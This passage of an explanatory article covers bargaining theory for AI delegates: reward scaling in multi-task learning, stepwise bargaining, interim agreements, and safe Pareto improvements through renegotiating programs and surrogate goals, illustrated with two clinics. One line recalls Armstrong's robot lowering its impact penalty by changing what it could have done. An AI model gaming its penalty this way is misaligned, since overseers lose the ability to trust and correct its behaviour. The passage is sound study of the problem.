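In return, DiBS-MTL is robust to badly scaled rewards. On the robot benchmark with its usual rewards, DiBS-MTL succeeded 89% of the time and Nash-MTL 97%. Murthy and colleagues then distorted the reward for one job, for example by raising it to the fourth power while keeping its sign. DiBS-MTL still succeeded 85% of the time in that test, but training with Nash-MTL became so unstable that they could not report a result.

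They attribute the difference to the Nash solution's sensitivity to such distortions, but that can't be the whole explanation. A distortion that keeps the order of a task's losses normally just multiplies the gradient at each point by a positive number, which the Nash-MTL weights cancel out. The instability may come from solving for the weights numerically. It may also come from the learning algorithm, since Murthy and colleagues note that distorting a reward can change the loss in less orderly ways.

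Results for the molecule benchmark are also hard to compare. In one comparison, the best version of DiBS-MTL did 67% worse than separate networks and Nash-MTL did 165% worse, but Navon and colleagues had reported 62% for Nash-MTL.

### How stages change the division

Bargaining in stages can change who gets what, even if every step leaves everyone better off. Suppose two parties have fallbacks of (0, 0) and can at first reach only payoffs with *x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, perhaps because helping the second party takes twice as many staff hours. The Nash solution is (4, 2). Later, they can reach any payoffs with *x* + *y* ≤ 10. If (4, 2) becomes their new fallback, they split the 4 extra points equally and end at (6, 4). If they had waited and bargained once from (0, 0), they would have reached (5, 5).

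| | In two stages | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (4, 2), then (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Equal gains | (2⅔, 2⅔), then (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The second party gained at both stages but ended up with one point less than if the parties had bargained over everything at once. If the first party had been the harder one to help in the first stage, the result would have been (4, 6). Whoever decides which issue comes first can therefore shift 2 points from one party to the other. A clinic, or the operator, could put the issues that favour it first without breaking the guarantee.

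Splitting the gains equally avoids this. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, made that property a formal requirement, the axiom of step-by-step negotiation. Let *F*(*S*, *d*) be the agreement that a rule selects from the set of possible payoffs *S* when the disagreement point is *d*. If *S* lies inside a larger set *T*, the axiom requires

*F*(*T*, *d*) = *F*(*T*, *F*(*S*, *d*))

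whenever *T* still offers everyone a gain over the first agreement. Settling the smaller problem first and using the result as the new disagreement point must not change the final outcome. Kalai used the axiom to characterise the proportional solutions, which raise everybody's payoff from *d* in a fixed ratio until no more is available. Equal gains is the version with a ratio of one to one.

The equal-gains rule, however, requires the parties to compare their payoffs. If the second party in the example counted in half-points, equal gains would give each party 6⅔ units, so the second party would get only 3⅓ of the original points instead of 5. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units. The clinics measure both payoffs in the same points, so they can use equal gains. If they can also transfer points one for one at every stage, the two rules give the same split, and the agenda affects the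 split only if some stage limits transfers.

Smaller stages would not solve the problem. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) studies parties who settle one issue after another, with each agreement becoming the disagreement point for the next. As the steps shrink, the Nash solution and several other rules lead to the same series of agreements, but that series still depends on the order of the issues. This dependence comes from changes in the set of possible agreements. When that set stays the same, moving the disagreement point part of the way towards the Nash solution leaves the solution unchanged (*Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*).

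### Interim agreements

A rule that ignores stages makes it easier to sign an interim agreement while something important is still unknown. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) considers parties who don't yet know how much there will be to share, and whose talks might break down before they find out. They would all like better fallbacks, but may refuse to sign anything that could weaken their position later. Rachmilevitch shows that, given some standard conditions, the proportional solutions are the only rules under which the parties can always find an interim agreement that helps everyone and doesn't affect the final one.

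Suppose that early in year 3 the clinics don't know whether they will have 19 points or 30. If their fallbacks are their exit values of 5 and 3, equal gains would give them (10.5, 8.5) or (16, 14). Signing an interim agreement for (7, 5) would leave each clinic 2 points better off if the talks collapse and wouldn't change the results if they succeed, so neither clinic has a strategic reason to refuse.

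A bargaining solution that Raiffa described in 1953 consists entirely of interim agreements, in which each party's payoff keeps rising towards the most it could get if the others kept only what they already had. Samet (2009), in *What if Achilles and the tortoise were to bargain?*, proves that parties who follow this path never reach a final agreement in finite time. For example, if two people who share a sum equally start by splitting half of it, they face the same problem with the other half. If the size of the stakes doesn't affect how long they take, splitting half of the remainder takes just as long each time. Samet suggests that a long series of interim treaties may sometimes prevent a settlement instead of preparing for one. The clinics can avoid this by setting a date on which they divide whatever is left.

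## Safe Pareto improvements: a guarantee measured against default play

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the strategies of several parties, or of AI delegates acting for them, that leaves everyone at least as well off as the original strategies would have, whatever outcome those would have produced. Unlike nearly every fallback so far, it doesn't require anyone to work out a number of points that the clinics could dispute.

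Suppose that if the clinics' talks fail in an ordinary year 3, the AI will halt abruptly, leaving Ash with 4 points and Birch with −6. The clinics could agree that failure will instead lead to an orderly exit, worth 5 points to Ash and 3 to Birch, and that each will otherwise bargain exactly as it would have without the agreement. Both clinics then gain if the talks fail, and nothing changes if they succeed, so nobody has to estimate how likely failure is. Under the Nash solution, successful talks still give Ash 20 points and Birch only 10. Ash can accept this more easily than it could accept the exit values as the new disagreement point, which would cut its share to 16.

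DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define the idea formally. Let *p* be a list of strategies, one for each party, and let *U*ᵢ(*p*) be the payoff that party *i* gets from them. A change *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for every party *i* and every *p*,

and at least one party does strictly better for at least one *p*. In their example, two parties who would have fought over a territory hold a lottery for it instead, and each one's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war.

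The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on conflict between AI systems, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 (*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*). Oesterheld proposed giving an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its principals care about.

### Improving a game without predicting it

People who agree that conflict is wasteful may still disagree about what would happen without an agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. A player who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who dares and who swerves would give each player 3 on average. But if each player expects to dare while the other swerves,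 neither will accept the coin toss.

Their solution is to replace the game with a better one that has the same structure:

| What the players would have done | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Rescaling a player's payoffs in this way doesn't change which move is best for that player, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to play differently. The extra points come from a third move, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose it on its own, but the two can commit to using it and sharing the points.

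If the players instead agreed never to crash, daring would be safer and they might dare more often. The method therefore keeps the crash bad enough that their incentives don't change. It assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way once they have set aside moves that are always worse than another. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to an outsider who must decide which game two other people will play.

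Players often have to choose among several such improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat this choice as a bargaining problem whose disagreement point is playing the original game, so the disagreement point is a way of playing rather than a fixed list of payoffs.

### Running the default forward

Like default play, an inaction baseline runs a default policy forward instead of freezing a state of the world. If Ash's district shrinks, the outcome of default play reflects that, so a promise to improve on that outcome gives nobody a reason to hold on to Ash's patients.

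But the designer of an impact measure chooses the default policy, usually doing nothing, and then has to estimate what would have happened under it. For a safe Pareto improvement, the default is whatever the parties would have done, and the guarantee holds however that would have turned out. If the parties' strategies are computer programs, the delegates can calculate the default outcome by working out how the programs would act against each other, which nobody can do for Birch's no-AI value of 12.

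Default play can also end in disaster, as the driverless car does in the comparison world. An improvement on a payoff of −9 may still leave a party with −2. How much protection the parties get therefore depends on which improvement they adopt.

### Delegates that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for an improvement that each party would adopt for its own benefit. In their model, each party submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses an action. The parties submit at the same time, each choosing the program it expects to do best. Their expectations can be wrong, so even capable delegates may make incompatible demands.

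A renegotiation program contains a default program and a routine for improving on bad outcomes. It works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default.
2. If it does, calculate what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both routines propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the default outcome.

The parties may want different improvements, so the last step could restart the original argument. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the programs use a rule agreed in advance to pick an outcome that is Pareto efficient within the overlap.

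Suppose two clinics, Ash and Birch, win a joint grant of 100 points, and neither can use more than 60. The efficient splits run from (40, 60) to (60, 40). Each clinic sends a delegate, and if the delegates' demands add up to more than 100, the funder withdraws the grant. Both delegates demand 60, so the default outcome is (0, 0).

The least either clinic gets in any efficient split is 40 points. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs, (40, 40), the Pareto meet minimum. They argue that Ash loses nothing by adding to its set every outcome in which Birch gets exactly 40 and Ash gets 40 or more. Birch can do the same with the roles reversed. The additions overlap at (40, 40), so each clinic gets 40 points instead of none, although 20 points of the grant go to waste.

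Ash can safely make this offer because Birch could already get 40 by giving in to Ash's demand for 60. If Ash also offered (50, 50), Birch would have a reason to reject (60, 40) and take the 50.

The outcomes a delegate adds also depend on the one it would otherwise have reached. Suppose Ash and Birch would have settled on (50, 35). If Ash added (40, 40) to its set, the rule might pick that outcome, and Ash would lose 10 points, so Ash instead adds outcomes that give Birch 40 and itself at least 50. If both extend their sets in this way, each gets at least the higher of 40 and its default payoff.

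The proof assumes that the delegates can read each other's code exactly and that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Ash must also be certain that a program that never renegotiates will treat Ash's delegate the same whether or not that delegate is willing to renegotiate. And Ash must be certain that if Birch's program reacts to the extra offers, it will only add some of the same outcomes to its own set. Even then, the theorem shows only that Ash does no worse in expectation by extending its set. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a party will extend its set if it expects to lose nothing by doing so.

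### Why the guarantee stops at 40

More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily recover the wasted 20 points. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each round's outcome become the default for the next, much like a fallback reset to the last agreement. They prove that the parties can improve on the outcome in every round and still finish arbitrarily close to (40, 40).

This can happen if each delegate expects the other to make larger and larger concessions, ending with an offer that gives the delegate who waits almost 60. Each delegate's best plan is then to concede very little in each round and wait. If both do this, they might finish ten rounds at (40.1, 40.1). The proof shows that the assumptions allow such beliefs, not that they are common, so nobody can promise the clinics more than 40 on those assumptions alone.

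The guarantee is also only as good as the worst efficient outcome. If either clinic could use the whole grant, the efficient splits would run from (0, 100) to (100, 0), and the guarantee would secure nothing for either clinic. The clinics' yearly points have the same problem. If the AI can divide the 30 points of an ordinary year 3 in any way, the guarantee would raise Birch from the −6 of an abrupt halt to 0, which is still below its exit value of 3.

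### When the guarantee changes the default

Armstrong's robot reduced its penalty by changing what it could have done. A guarantee measured against default play raises a similar worry, because the parties choose their default strategies knowing the guarantee exists.

Return to the grant, and suppose Ash is deciding whether to demand 50 or 60. It thinks Birch will accept 40 with probability *s* and otherwise hold out for 50. A demand for 50 succeeds either way. A demand for 60 gives Ash the following on average:

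- 60*s* without the guarantee
- 60*s* + 40(1 − *s*) with it

Without the guarantee, Ash should demand 60 only if *s* is above five sixths, but with it, *s* only has to be above one half. If *s* is 60%, the guarantee raises the value of demanding 60 from 36 to 52, so Ash switches from demanding 50 to demanding 60.

If Birch then holds out for 50, the demands clash and each clinic gets 40. With the same demands and no guarantee, Birch would get nothing. But if the guarantee had never existed, Ash would have demanded 50 and Birch would have got 50. The promise to leave nobody worse off than under default play therefore holds for the strategies the clinics chose, but not for the ones they would have chosen without the guarantee. The difference is similar to that between the stepwise and inaction baselines, because a comparison with the clinics' actual strategies takes as given whatever the guarantee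 has already changed.

Agreeing to replace an abrupt halt with an orderly exit has the same weakness. Once failure yields 3 points instead of −6, Birch may hold out for 14, and Ash may regret having agreed.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes the parties' programs as given and asks whether extending them does any harm. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, acknowledges the problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects parties to refuse an improvement if taking part would encourage the other side to demand more, and gives two ways to make that condition precise:

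- *Participation independence:* a party demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part.
- *Foreknowledge independence:* a party demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

Ash can meet the first condition and fail the second. Its program demands 60 whether or not Birch's program renegotiates, but Ash would have written a program that demanded 50 if it had known that Birch's would not renegotiate. DiGiovanni gives an example with the same figures, as percentages of a pie. Birch can check the first condition by reading Ash's program, but not the second, because it depends on the program Ash would have written otherwise.

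Rescaling the payoffs, as in Chicken, would avoid the incentive to demand more, but it can't help with the grant. If both (40, 60) and (60, 40) could happen by default, neither can change, because any gain for one clinic would be a loss for the other. A straight-line rescaling that leaves 40 and 60 unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get further by bringing in an outsider. In Chicken without the third move, the payoffs total −18 if both players dare and 6 otherwise. The players sell a security beforehand and agree that if both would have dared, they will swerve instead and pay its holder 24 points. That still leaves them with −9 each, so daring is as bad for them as before. A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay 24/36, or two thirds of a point, for the security, and the players share this and keep it whatever happens.

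This works only if the players make no other commitments before the sale, since such commitments could raise the price by making a crash more likely. Suppose one player committed beforehand to daring half the time and the other didn't react. The price would rise to 2 points. The player who committed would gain two thirds of a point, and the other would lose the same amount.

### Parties that refuse to take part

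The guarantee covers the parties only if all of them renegotiate. If Ash demands 60 because it is counting on the guarantee, and Birch refuses to renegotiate and holds out for 50, both get nothing, whereas each would have had 50 without the guarantee. DiGiovanni sees preventing this as one advantage of foreknowledge independence, although he says the precise argument for requiring such independence is still unclear.

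A party that refuses to renegotiate might also bargain harder against those who are willing to. DiGiovanni replies that Ash can reserve its fallback offer for parties that don't bargain harder. Birch would then lose the offer by doing so, and would have no reason to. But Birch might react to the mere fact that Ash renegotiates, without examining the terms. The published program also makes its offer unconditionally, which DiGiovanni says invites exploitation, and he says the program needs reworking. Birch could narrow its own set to (40, 60), knowing it would still get 40 if Ash refused.

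The order of decisions may also matter. An AI that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to keep its demands modest, because it loses something when somebody carries out a threat against that goal. It lacks this reason if it sets its demands first and leaves its successor to adopt the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni is still investigating whether surrogate goals therefore have to come before any other bargaining commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the agenda has progressed but that very limited capacity is holding it back.
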